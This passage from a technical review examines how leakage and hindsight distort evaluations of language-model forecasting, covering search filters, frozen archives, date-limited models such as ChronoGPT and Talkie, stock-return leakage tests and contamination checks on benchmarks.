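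Some evaluators add further filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* combines a search engine's date limit with a language model that looks for leaks, limits on the dates that its data tools can return, and a ban on the sites that settle the questions. A filter that looks for leaks should not be given the answer, because it may then remove correct predictions and make the question harder than it was at the time. The filter in Agentic Time Machine is given the answer, and Wang and colleagues report that it withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast was right. Wang and colleagues' own filter is given neither the question nor the answer, and it withheld 16 per cent of about 300,000 pages. When they checked a sample of 3,087 pages more carefully, they found 14 that had passed the filter but disclosed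 later information.

### Question sets chosen with hindsight

The choice of questions can favour a model even when its training cutoff precedes the outcomes and its search results don't reveal them. For Hindcast, Ye and colleagues wanted resolved Polymarket questions that people had discussed on Reddit before the outcome was known. A language model searched the old posts and judged how strongly they supported the outcome that had occurred. The researchers kept only markets with strong support, then selected among these to balance the answers, leaving 216 of the original 3,427.

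Each post dates from before the outcome, but the markets in the set were selected using their outcomes. If Reddit was confidently wrong about an election, that election was likely to be excluded. A model that reads Reddit will therefore do better on this set than on markets in general. A fairer rule would keep every market with enough discussion, whichever outcome the discussion favoured.

Balancing the answers has a drawback too, because it penalises forecasters who have learned how often markets resolve to yes. In the original pool 83 per cent of markets resolved to no, compared with 51 per cent in the final set. A forecaster who always gave yes a probability of 0.17, the rate in the original pool, would score about 0.14 on that pool but 0.35 on the balanced set, worse than someone who always said 0.5.

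Wang and colleagues try to keep hindsight out of their questions by deciding in advance how to write them. They take scheduled events from calendars published before the as-of date and calculate each threshold from earlier figures, as in the GDP question. But they acknowledge that some questions in their first release were written by a person or program that could see the outcomes.

### Frozen archives

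Storing pages as they stood at a known time removes most search leaks, because the model can't see later edits or new sidebars. The evaluator saves documents with the date of capture, never changes them, and lets the model search only those captured before the as-of date.

Hindcast's archive holds about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Its database checks every document's creation time against the as-of date before returning it, so no query can retrieve later documents. Searching the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B's score, for example, fell from 0.234 to 0.179. The selection of markets probably inflates these gains, but they show that a model can benefit from search even when it is limited to documents from before the as-of date.

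Across the eight models with detailed records, search produced a net gain of 16 correct sports forecasts but a net loss of 31 correct entertainment forecasts. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a certain song would top the American chart. Most songs don't, and the models without search usually predicted that the song would not. The models with search treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that it would.

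Hindcast may still contain some hindsight. Ye and colleagues dropped posts with a voting score below 5 or fewer than three comments, but some votes and comments may have arrived after the as-of date, so a post could have been kept because later events made it popular. A recent language model also ranks the posts, and its training text included some information about how things turned out.

OracleProto keeps more of the open web. It runs live searches with a date limit, passes the results through a filter that is given neither the question nor the answer, and saves the queries and results. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a frozen archive, because a new search may return different results. But in one experiment they replayed saved results to four models under different rules, so the underlying material stayed the same. The table gives scores out of 100.

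| Model | No search | Date limit and filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45 | 56 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 58 | 73 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41 | 59 | 72 |

Removing the filter raised every score by 13 to 16 points, while the best and worst of the 27 configurations in the main test were only 11 points apart. How an evaluator filters search results can therefore affect scores more than which model is tested. Leakage explains only part of the gain, because the filter kept only about 40 per cent of the results and also removed harmless material, such as schedules of future events.

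In a sample of 10,000 filtered results from the main test, 137 still contained facts from after the as-of date. A model could see at most 20 results per question before filtering, or about eight after. If these leaks were spread evenly, roughly one attempt in ten would have included one.

An archive of old pages does not restore the old search engine's ranking, which has to be handled separately. *OWE-Bench*'s snapshot slightly favoured papers and software that became prominent after the as-of date, about as much as live search did. Wang and colleagues rank the documents in their archive by matching words, with word frequencies calculated only from earlier documents. Tao and colleagues save the results of searches made while the questions are open, which preserves both the ranking and the pages. The searches have to be saved before the outcome is known, so this method cannot be used to build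 a test from questions that have already been resolved.

The choice of archive also affects the score. When Tao and colleagues switched from one search service's saved results to another's, a model's Brier score changed by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models. All the models they tested did worse than the market. Wang and colleagues' best agents, which used an archive of 20 million news pages and filtered web search, matched the market on 54 questions. The two studies used different questions and sources, so neither result settles how models compare with traders.

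A frozen archive controls only what the model reads during the test, so a model with a later training cutoff may already have read the outcomes in training. Tao and colleagues therefore test a model only on questions opened after its release, and Wang and colleagues designed their question generator so that it can be rerun for any later date their news archive covers.

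## Models trained only on earlier text

A temporal split leaves an evaluator with only the outcomes since a model's training cutoff, often a few months' worth. Training a new model on older text gives a much longer test period. If the text ends in 1999, the model can forecast every year from 2000 onwards, and the evaluator can score those forecasts today. A date-limited model also comes closest to the truly ignorant model in Lopez-Lira and colleagues' definition of lookahead bias. But date-limited models are small and weak by current standards.

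### Building a date-limited model

Developers start with text whose date they know. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT and a related encoder, ChronoBERT, which were trained only on text available at each point in time. The *DatedGPT* team sorted a public collection of web pages by the date on which a crawler, a program that copies web pages, saved each page. A page saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't describe the events of 2016.

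There are two ways to make a version for each year. The DatedGPT team trained twelve models from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens, which took roughly 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics chip per model. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, instead trained one model on a trillion tokens in date order and saved a copy after each year's text. The single run takes less computing per version, but later versions have also had more training. If the 2024 copy performs better on a 2015 headline than the 2014 copy does, the reason could be either knowledge from later text or the additional training.

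Even the way a model splits text into tokens can reveal when a document was written. Brini found that treating numbers as whole words would have made 2008 and 2015 one token each but split 2019 and 2024 into two, a difference the model could have used to date documents. Brini therefore made every digit a separate token.

After this first stage, a model can only continue a text. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and good answers, most of which come from people or models with knowledge of the present. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used GPT-4.1 to screen public examples and kept about 425,000 that it classified, with full confidence, as needing no knowledge from after 1999. They trained every yearly version of ChronoGPT on the same examples, and they suspect that this made the language of all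 the versions more like that of one era.

*DatedGPT* made about 60,000 examples for each year from that year's web pages. A current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turned each page into questions and answers, and a script rejected any example containing a word that was not on the page, apart from a list of connecting words. This rule keeps out new names and facts, but hindsight could still affect the choice of material, because another current model rated which pages were worth using.

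The last step is to match each document to a model version. Arunkumar and colleagues gave every Federal Reserve document from year *y* to the ChronoGPT version whose training text ended on 31 December of year *y* − 1. This rule prevents leakage but also excludes some legitimate information. The question about a British recession, asked as of February 2023, would go to the version ending in December 2022. A question asked in December 2023 would go to the same version, which would lack eleven months of news available at the time.

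Any other trained component in the system needs a cutoff too. In one of Brini's tests, a separate search model selected passages from earnings calls for a dated ChronoGPT model to read. Replacing only the search model with its 2024 version improved ChronoGPT's predictions of what executives had answered. The newer search model found the passage containing the answer more often (for 65.8 per cent of questions, up from 63.5), and nearly all of the gain disappeared when Brini removed that passage.

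### The main families

The table below lists four other model families alongside ChronoGPT and DatedGPT or, for earlier periods, in place of them. PIT-4B is the largest model that Kelly and colleagues trained. *NoLBERT* (Kakhbod and Li, 2025) describes a small encoder for economic research. TypewriterLM, from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), and Talkie, from *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), were trained on old books and other historical documents.

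The last column gives scores on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. For model families with yearly versions, the score is for the 2024 version.

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Cutoff | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.55 billion | 70 billion | Yearly, 1999–2024 | 44% |
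| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 100 billion per version | Yearly, 2013–2024 | 53% |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 1 trillion | Yearly, 2013–2024 | 72% |
| NoLBERT | 0.1 billion | – | 1995 | – |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion, read 2.6 times | 1913 | 36% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 | 50% |

Kelly and colleagues argue that date-limited models have lagged mainly because they were small, and that avoiding leakage reduces performance very little. PIT-4B's 72 per cent is close to the 76 per cent of Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size with no date limit. But across the seven tests they report, PIT-4B averaged 58.1 per cent, well below that Gemma model's 69.2 and about the same as the 58.5 of a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, a quarter of PIT-4B's size.

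Historical text also has to be converted from printed pages into digital text, and the conversion method affects how efficiently a model learns. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. They also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead.

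### Checking that the cutoff holds

A date-limited model is useful only if its training data contains no text from after its cutoff. He et al. tested the 26 yearly versions of ChronoGPT by asking each to complete prompts about six presidential elections and six major events, such as the outbreak of COVID-19. The versions got 143 of 163 answers right when the outcome came before their cutoff, and none of 149 when it came after.

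This rules out heavy leakage, but it relies on the same twelve prompts throughout, and a model can fail to name an outcome covered in its training text. For example, the version trained on text up to 2016 named George W. Bush as the winner of the 2008 election, which Barack Obama won.

*DatedGPT* measures how predictable company headlines from different quarters are to each model. For the 2020 version, headlines became steadily less predictable after the cutoff, as they should if the cutoff works, and the other versions showed the same pattern. But the measure averages over many headlines, so a small number of leaked pages would hardly affect it.

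Kakhbod and Li tested NoLBERT on 20 words whose meanings had shifted. For example, they hid the word "token" in a sentence about a token of gratitude and in another about a cryptocurrency token. NoLBERT typically gave the hidden word about 16 times as much probability in the sentence that used the older sense. This shows that the model learned the language of its period, but the test would not detect a share price that had leaked into the training text. Kakhbod and Li also excluded training text from before 1976, because a model that mixes eras can misread a phrase like "running a program", which once meant organising an event.

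The most informative check compares a model's recall of events before and after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025, and counted an answer only if it gave the right year and some correct detail not in the question. TimeCapsuleLLM, which has an 1875 cutoff, recalled no events from either period, so its failure to recall later events doesn't show that its training data was free of later text. Talkie's conversational version recalled 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff and none after it. When the year did not have to be right, the figures were 53.3 and 0.9 per cent. TypewriterLM recalled at most 6.2 per cent of earlier events and 0.1 per cent of later ones, which is a single event.

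### How later text gets into old corpora

Talkie's training text was supposed to end in 1930, but some later text got in. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what laws he had signed, the model named Franklin Roosevelt and three measures from the New Deal, his economic programme. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so the model could have guessed his name, but not the laws.

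Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in another. They also report that the larger model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

The program used to filter the corpus looked for anachronistic phrases but missed some. Some modern documents carry the wrong date, and old books may have later introductions or footnotes. Newer scanning software based on AI models also sometimes inserts modern facts into the text it transcribes.

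Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and similar traces from their books, but TypewriterLM still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this information to journals and other series. The library catalogue sometimes gave the year in which a series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be mistaken for a text from before 1913.

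Sorting web pages by crawl date avoids most of these problems, because later additions to a page, such as footnotes, don't change the copy a crawler has already saved. ChronoGPT is more exposed to them because its corpus includes archived news and scientific papers as well as web pages. He et al. acknowledge that errors in digitising printed material can attach the wrong date to a document.

### What leakage adds to stock-market returns

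Model families with a version for each yearly training cutoff let researchers measure the effect of leakage. *DatedGPT* asked models whether each of 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 was good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's share price. In the clean test, each year's headlines went to the version whose training text ended the year before. In the leaky test, all the headlines went to the 2024 version.

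The table shows how much higher the next day's return was, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), when a model's answer was one standard deviation better. The Sharpe ratio, an investment's average return divided by its volatility, is for a portfolio that buys shares with good news and bets against those with bad news. "Tuned" models have had instruction training, unlike "base" models.

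| Model | Return, clean → leaky | Sharpe ratio, clean → leaky | Lookahead premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, tuned | 28.3 → 33.0 | 3.20 → 3.65 | 26.4 (*t* = 10.7) |
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 → 5.9 | 0.78 → 1.27 | 7.7 (*t* = 3.1) |
| PIT-4B, tuned | 5.9 → 9.7 | 0.86 → 1.46 | 12.2 (*t* = 4.0) |
| PIT-4B, base | 29.6 → 32.7 | 3.37 → 3.52 | 40.1 (*t* = 11.0) |

The lookahead premium in the last column comes from a regression that splits the leaky answer into the clean answer and the difference between the two. With *r* for the next day's return, *s* for the clean version's answer and *b* for the leaky version's,

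*r* = *β*₁*s* + *β*₂(*b* − *s*) + company effect + date effect + error.

For the tuned DatedGPT, *β*₂ was 0.472 percentage points. The next day's return was therefore 0.47 points higher, on average, when the leaky version rated a headline good and the clean version rated it neutral than when both rated it neutral. The difference between their ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.56 steps, so an increase of one standard deviation corresponded to a return 0.472 × 0.56 = 0.264 points, or 26.4 basis points, higher.

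The rise from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points, or about 17 per cent, is a better measure of how much leakage inflated the result than this figure is.

A positive *β*₂ does not prove leakage either. Rearranging the regression shows that *β*₂ is the weight on the leaky model's answer after controlling for the clean model's answer. A second clean model's answer would also get some weight, because the two models' errors partly cancel. Running the same regression with two clean versions of the model, such as those trained on text ending one and two years before each headline, would show how much of the premium arises this way.

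The 2024 version might also do better because its training text was better, whether or not that text included the outcomes. The team considers this unlikely because they trained every DatedGPT version from scratch on the same amount of text, and PIT-4B's clean versions performed steadily after 2014. But equal amounts of text can differ in quality. The tuned DatedGPT scored 47 per cent on HellaSwag with text to 2013 and 54 per cent with text to 2024, which suggests that later web pages made for better training. However, Brini cites the PALM study, which compared models on the same news and found no evidence that newer versions predicted returns better than the ones they replaced. Leakage probably explains some of the 17 per cent, but the comparison can't show how much.

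Kelly and colleagues found no such advantage for the leaky version of PIT-4B. They built portfolios for 2014 to May 2020 from the model's embedding of each news story, the list of numbers that represents the text, rather than asking the model for a verdict. Portfolios from the clean versions had Sharpe ratios of about 1.0 to 1.5, close to those from the leaky ones. In one comparison, the portfolio from the tuned clean version earned 11.3 per cent a year more than the returns of its leaky counterpart could explain.

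With just over six years of data, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.4, so the true ratios could differ considerably even though the estimates are "close". The method may also matter. Brini points out that a model answering a question can state what it has read about an outcome, whereas a regression on embeddings can use only what the embeddings encode.

Brini also found that later embeddings gave no advantage in predicting returns, but the 2024 versions were somewhat better at predicting companies' next earnings surprises. Of the 96 premiums Brini calculated, at most four remained statistically significant after correction for that many tests, and all four were for company fundamentals such as earnings.

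### Why the GDP test found nothing

Arunkumar and colleagues made a similar comparison for GDP forecasts and found no detectable effect of memory. They made 150 monthly forecasts, three for each quarter, from eleven economic indicators as they stood at the time. They then added a language model's answers about the latest Federal Reserve document on five subjects, such as inflation risk. They calculated the premium as the percentage by which forecast error was lower with a leaky model's answers than with those of the yearly ChronoGPT.

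For the eight leaky models, the premiums ranged from −0.9 to +3.4 per cent. The test could reliably detect only premiums of at least 8.8 to 13.1 per cent, depending on the model, so it couldn't distinguish a small benefit from none.

The results also depended heavily on two years. Leaving out 2020 moved the range of premiums to between 0 and 7.7 per cent, and leaving out 2021 made every premium negative. The yearly ChronoGPT had probably done badly in 2021, which made every other model look better by comparison. Memorisation of 2021 is unlikely to explain the drop, because the ChronoGPT version trained only on text to 2011 showed it too.

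The design gave memory little chance to help, because the models never forecast GDP themselves and could affect the result only through their answers on the five subjects. The indicators were also weak predictors of GDP, doing no better than the average of past growth. They predicted inflation much better, but no premium there remained significant after correction for multiple tests either, and two leaky models appeared to do worse than the clean one.

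Stock returns give a test far more power, mainly because there are so many of them. The tuned DatedGPT's premium of 26.4 basis points has a standard error of about 2.5. With 50 independent headlines instead of 61,290, the standard error would be about 35 times as large, and the *t*-statistic would fall from 10.7 to about 0.3, too low to distinguish the premium from zero.

Returns also vary between companies on the same day, so researchers can subtract the market's overall movement and still compare companies with good news to those with bad. America, by contrast, has only one GDP figure per quarter, and the large swings of 2020 and 2021 account for more of the forecast error than all the other quarters. At this study's precision, detecting a premium of 3.4 per cent would take at least 335 quarters, or about 84 years.

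### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

Date-limited models are far less capable than the best current models, whose forecasting ability is what people mostly want to know about. *DatedGPT* reports that the tuned 2024 versions of ChronoGPT, PIT-4B and DatedGPT scored between 23 and 25 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Each question has four options, so they did no better than guessing. A poor forecast from one of these models is therefore little evidence of what a frontier model would have predicted with the same information.

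Training larger date-limited models would help, but they may not match current frontier models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind the current frontier. A developer who wanted a frontier model for every past year would also have to pay for many very large training runs.

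He and colleagues reply that a small clean model can give a conservative lower bound. They traded on headlines from January 2007 to July 2023 and compared the yearly ChronoGPT with ordinary models. ChronoGPT's portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, while a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters reached 1.53 and a Llama model with 3 billion reached 1.76. Since ChronoGPT is smaller and had less training text, they conclude that at least 54 to 62 per cent of the apparent predictability would remain without leakage.

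"At least" is too strong. Over 16 and a half years, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.25, so ChronoGPT's true figure could easily be 0.6. The comparison also assumes that, apart from leakage, the larger models' only advantage is greater ability, but models differ in many ways that affect how they process headlines. In the same test, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored only 0.38, so the same arithmetic would imply that 250 per cent of its predictability survives without leakage. The result does support the simpler claim that headlines contain some information about future returns that a model can use without hindsight. DatedGPT's clean Sharpe ratio of 3.20 also supports this.

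Date-limited models are more convincing controls when researchers compare clean and leaky versions of one family. Architecture and size then stay the same, which removes most of the differences that spoil a comparison between ChronoGPT and Llama. The result still applies only to models of that size. Larger models recall rarer facts, so leakage could well raise their scores more, but Brini leaves open whether the effect grows with size. Estimating the effect for a frontier system would require a control matched to that system.

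Until such controls are available, the choice of model depends on the task. Kakhbod and Li recommend small date-limited models for predicting outcomes that a text does not state, such as how a share price will react to an earnings call. For summarising or classifying a text under precise instructions, they consider leakage a limited risk and prefer a large modern model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues would treat fewer tasks as low-risk, because picking out what is important in a text fails their test for lookahead bias.

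## What scores before and after the cutoff show

A common check for contamination compares a model's scores on items dated before and after its training cutoff. Researchers often read lower scores on the later items as a sign that the model memorised the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that such a decline alone cannot measure leakage, because recency produces the same pattern. In their test, four of five leading models scored better on the older questions, even though every question had resolved after the models' cutoffs. However, some declines have a shape that recency would not easily produce.

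### Early results on programming problems

In March 2023, Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent easy ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) followed this up by testing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both had a September 2021 cutoff, on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it.

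They also counted how often each problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, as a stand-in for how often it appeared in training text. Among earlier problems of equal difficulty, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of this count raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 4.5 per cent. Among later problems, the count made no difference (95 per cent interval −1.4 to 1.4 per cent). This is better evidence of memorisation than a drop in scores alone, which could occur because the later problems were harder. Greater difficulty would not obviously explain why popularity stopped helping.

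The effect is modest, however. If the logarithms are natural, a problem with 100 times as many mentions has about 22 per cent higher odds of being passed, enough to raise a pass rate of 30 per cent to about 34. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the effect was 2.5 per cent before the cutoff and 1.4 per cent after it, a difference that could be due to chance. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the analysis counts every test as a separate trial, and a program that fails one test of a problem often fails others. The problems also changed, as the typical input in the published example tests grew from 18 characters to 38, and the difficulty ratings may not fully reflect this.

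Roberts and colleagues found a starker contrast on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually single numbers. Neither model solved any of the 72 puzzles from after the cutoff. People normally write a program to find the answer, but the models had to give the number directly. Their success on the earlier puzzles is therefore hard to explain without memory. But their failure on the later ones is weak evidence of how well they could solve such puzzles by writing a program.

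Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 programming problems for *LiveCodeBench*, published between May 2023 and May 2024 and nearly all from the contest sites LeetCode and AtCoder. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, released around September 2023, solved about 60 per cent of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o's score also fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, around its stated cutoff.

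Two comparisons make leakage the likely explanation for the drop in DeepSeek's LeetCode scores. Its scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable, so it was not doing worse on recent problems in general. GPT-4 Turbo, whose April 2023 cutoff came before all the problems, showed no comparable drop, so LeetCode problems probably had not suddenly become much harder. DeepSeek's developers had also noticed unusually high scores on LeetCode contests from July and August.

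The evidence for Codestral, a model from Mistral, is weaker. Codestral solved 36.5 per cent of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3 per cent of later ones. With so few problems, that 8.2-point gap has a standard error of at least about 4 points, so it could be due to chance.

*Perish or Flourish* (2026) compared GPT-4o's programs in four languages. On tasks from after the cutoff, its success rate fell from 52.0 to 32.8 per cent in Java and from 35.8 to 21.6 per cent in Scala, but stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training text. This fits memorisation, but low scores also have less room to fall. If harder tasks cut every score by 40 per cent, a success rate of 10 per cent would fall by only 4 points.

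### Recent results in both directions

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from English and Chinese medical forums. A grading model checked each answer against criteria drawn from a doctor's reply. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set. The largest drop was 3.99 points, for Kimi K2.

Comparing later cases with the full set understates the gap between earlier and later cases, because the full set includes the later ones. If half the cases came after Kimi K2's cutoff, it would score about 8 points lower on the later cases than on the earlier ones. But the 32 declines are not independent evidence, because the models answered many of the same cases. If recent cases were harder, most of the scores would fall together.

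Yan and colleagues attribute the declines to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge. To examine the second cause, they gave six models cases from January 2026, with and without retrieved medical documents. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
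| Baichuan M3 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

The documents recovered the whole loss for Qwen3-14B and more than half of it for four other models, but only about a seventh of it for GPT-5.2. This suggests that missing knowledge explains part of the decline. But the researchers did not report how much similar documents helped on older cases. If they helped equally there, the gap between old and new cases would remain. An audit of the leading models' worst answers also found that the main problem was more often a failure to adapt knowledge to the patient, and rarely a lack of knowledge.

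*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found no sharp fall in scores. The benchmark has 322 programming problems in which a program has to discover hidden information by sending queries to a judge. To check for contamination, the researchers averaged each of six models' scores over all problems from a given year onwards. As they moved the starting year forward, the averages changed gradually.

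That method can hide a sudden drop in scores. Suppose a model solves 50 per cent of problems in every year from 2018 to 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025, with equal numbers each year. The average is 47.5 per cent from 2018 onwards, 45 from 2022 onwards and 40 from 2024 onwards. Only the last point, for 2025 alone, shows the score of 30, so a sudden fall of 20 points looks gradual. The starting years also don't line up with each model's training cutoff. The result makes a very large drop less likely, but it is weak evidence against a moderate one.

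Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, likewise found no visible fall in scores on recent English-language editions of Poland's final examinations for medical and dental students. Each edition has about 175 questions, so a model that answers 75 per cent correctly has a standard error of about 3 percentage points on one edition, and a small decline would be hard to see.

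Even heavy leakage of exam questions might produce only a small decline in scores after the cutoff. Lasik and colleagues searched the web for 194 questions from a 2023 medical examination. The best search result contained the question in 169 cases, but it also gave the correct answer in only 36. A model that would otherwise score 75 per cent would gain less than 5 points from memorising just those 36 answers. More answers may exist on pages the search did not return, but many preparation sites show the question for free and charge for the answer.

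The researchers also tested whether models could pick out a question's original wording from altered versions. The estimated contamination for Llama 3.3 was 17.5 to 18 per cent for the 2015 edition and 13.5 to 18 per cent for the 2026 edition, which appeared more than two years after the model's cutoff. Estimates of this size are therefore poor evidence that the model had read the older editions. But Polish examiners reuse questions, sometimes with small changes, so the 2026 edition may not have been entirely new.

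### Questions that a model wrote from scientific papers

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) present the most extensive challenge to this kind of check in *Test of Time*. They suspected that how people construct questions determines whether a decline appears, even when the source material stays the same.

The study began with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from 1,098 of them into 1,643 questions. Each question had a single answer and required at least five steps of reasoning. Eight models from four companies, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025, answered the questions without web access.

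Scores rose by an average of 2.19 percentage points after the cutoff, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.61 to 3.78. Most of the rise came from physics, where all eight models improved, by an average of 3.6 points. In mathematics, six models improved and two declined, and the average rise of 0.8 points was too small to distinguish from zero.

The interval is probably too narrow. It treats the eight models' results in the two subjects as 16 independent observations, but all the models answered the same questions. If the later physics questions happened to be easier, every model's score would rise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers on arXiv may include more trivial results. The results are good evidence against a large general decline but weaker evidence for a real rise.

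The researchers next removed five meaningful terms from a paper's abstract and asked models to fill in the blanks. One blank came before "sub- and supermartingales" in a sentence about a convergence theorem. To answer the question o4-mini wrote from the same paper, a model had to give a formula that guarantees a certain kind of convergence. A model that had read the abstract could fill the blank from memory, but would need to recall or derive a mathematical result to answer the question.

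After the cutoff, fill-in-the-blank scores on abstracts from RealMath, an earlier collection of questions from mathematics papers, fell by 3.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for GPT-4o mini and 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B. The falls were smaller on 400 papers from the researchers' own collection. The table compares these falls with the same models' results on the questions written by o4-mini.

| Model | Written questions, mathematics | Written questions, physics | Fill in the blank |
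|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

This is the fairest comparison in the study, because the models and the collection of papers are the same, but its decline is the least certain. With about 2,000 blanks, each fall has a standard error of at least 2 points, so none of the three is distinguishable from zero. The larger falls come from different papers and different models. A decline on blanks also doesn't prove that a model memorised abstracts, because later abstracts may use newer terms that a model with an earlier cutoff doesn't know.

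Zhang and colleagues then used o4-mini to lightly rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems. It renamed variables, altered the setting and changed the test values to match, but kept the same solution. For example, it might change "array" to "list" or round brackets to square ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4 no longer showed a clear post-cutoff decline on the rewritten problems.

Rewriting had a less consistent effect on multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. The decline shrank from 2.7 to 0.6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a decline of 1.0 became a rise of 2.8 for GPT-4. But GPT-4o mini's score still declined by 5.0 points, compared with 7.6 before rewriting. Of the material tested, these questions are the closest to a test on past outcomes. Rewriting a question about an election doesn't change who won, so a model that remembers the winner can still answer.

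### Whether rewriting stops recall or hides exposure

These results could mean that rewriting prevents recall: the new question doesn't trigger what the model memorised from the source, so the score reflects reasoning. They could also mean that what the model learned from the source still contributes to its score, but a before-and-after comparison no longer detects it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence inside a model, using 40 papers known to be in the training text of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. For each paper, they took one fill-in-the-blank question and one written by a model. They then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their estimated influence on the answer:

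influence of *z* ≈ −∇*f*ᵀ (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *f* is the log probability of the answer, *L*(*z*) is the model's error in predicting document *z*, and ∇ is the direction in which changing the parameters changes a quantity fastest. The matrix *G* adjusts for how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction, and *λI* keeps the calculation stable. A document scores highly if further training on it would make the answer more likely.

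| Position of the source paper in the ranking | Fill in the blank | Written question |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| Among the first three | 100% | 25% |

The difference suggests that rewriting weakens the connection to the source. Some connection remains, because the right paper came first for 7 of the 40 written questions, whereas a random ranking would put it first about once in 10,000 attempts.

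The high figures for the blanks may also reflect shared wording rather than memory. The question contains most of the abstract, so training on the paper would affect the answer. The formula works just as well for papers that OLMo 2 never read, so ranking some of those would be a useful control. The ranking also doesn't show whether the source helped the model to answer correctly.

A test that doesn't use dates gives some support to the view that altered text leaves traces. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure how predictable a model finds each item in a dataset, then put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again. On unfamiliar data, the extra example usually helps. On familiar data, it adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorised. Their contamination score is

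*S* = (number of items that become less predictable) / (number of items).

When Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on cropped or otherwise altered items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the contamination score for the original MMLU rose sharply, so their test still detected the exposure. But they altered the training text and tested on the original, whereas Zhang and colleagues did the reverse. Training repeatedly on one benchmark is also much heavier exposure than having a paper appear once among billions of training documents. A high score may also come from related data, so it does not prove that the model trained on the benchmark itself.

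Neither reading is established, and they may apply to different material. Models may also have memorised little from the scientific papers. OLMo typically needed about a hundred documents containing a simple fact to learn it, and few theorems appear in that many. A model could therefore have trained on a paper without memorising its results. In that case, scores on the written questions would not decline after the cutoff, even if rewriting had no effect on recall.

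For the programming problems, the actual scores would be more informative than the gap between them, because rewriting the problems could close the gap in two ways. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of the old problems and 40 per cent of the new ones in their original form. If rewriting stops recall without changing the difficulty, the score on the old problems should fall to about 40. If the score on the new problems rises to 60 instead, the rewritten versions are probably easier, and memory may still be helping with the old ones.

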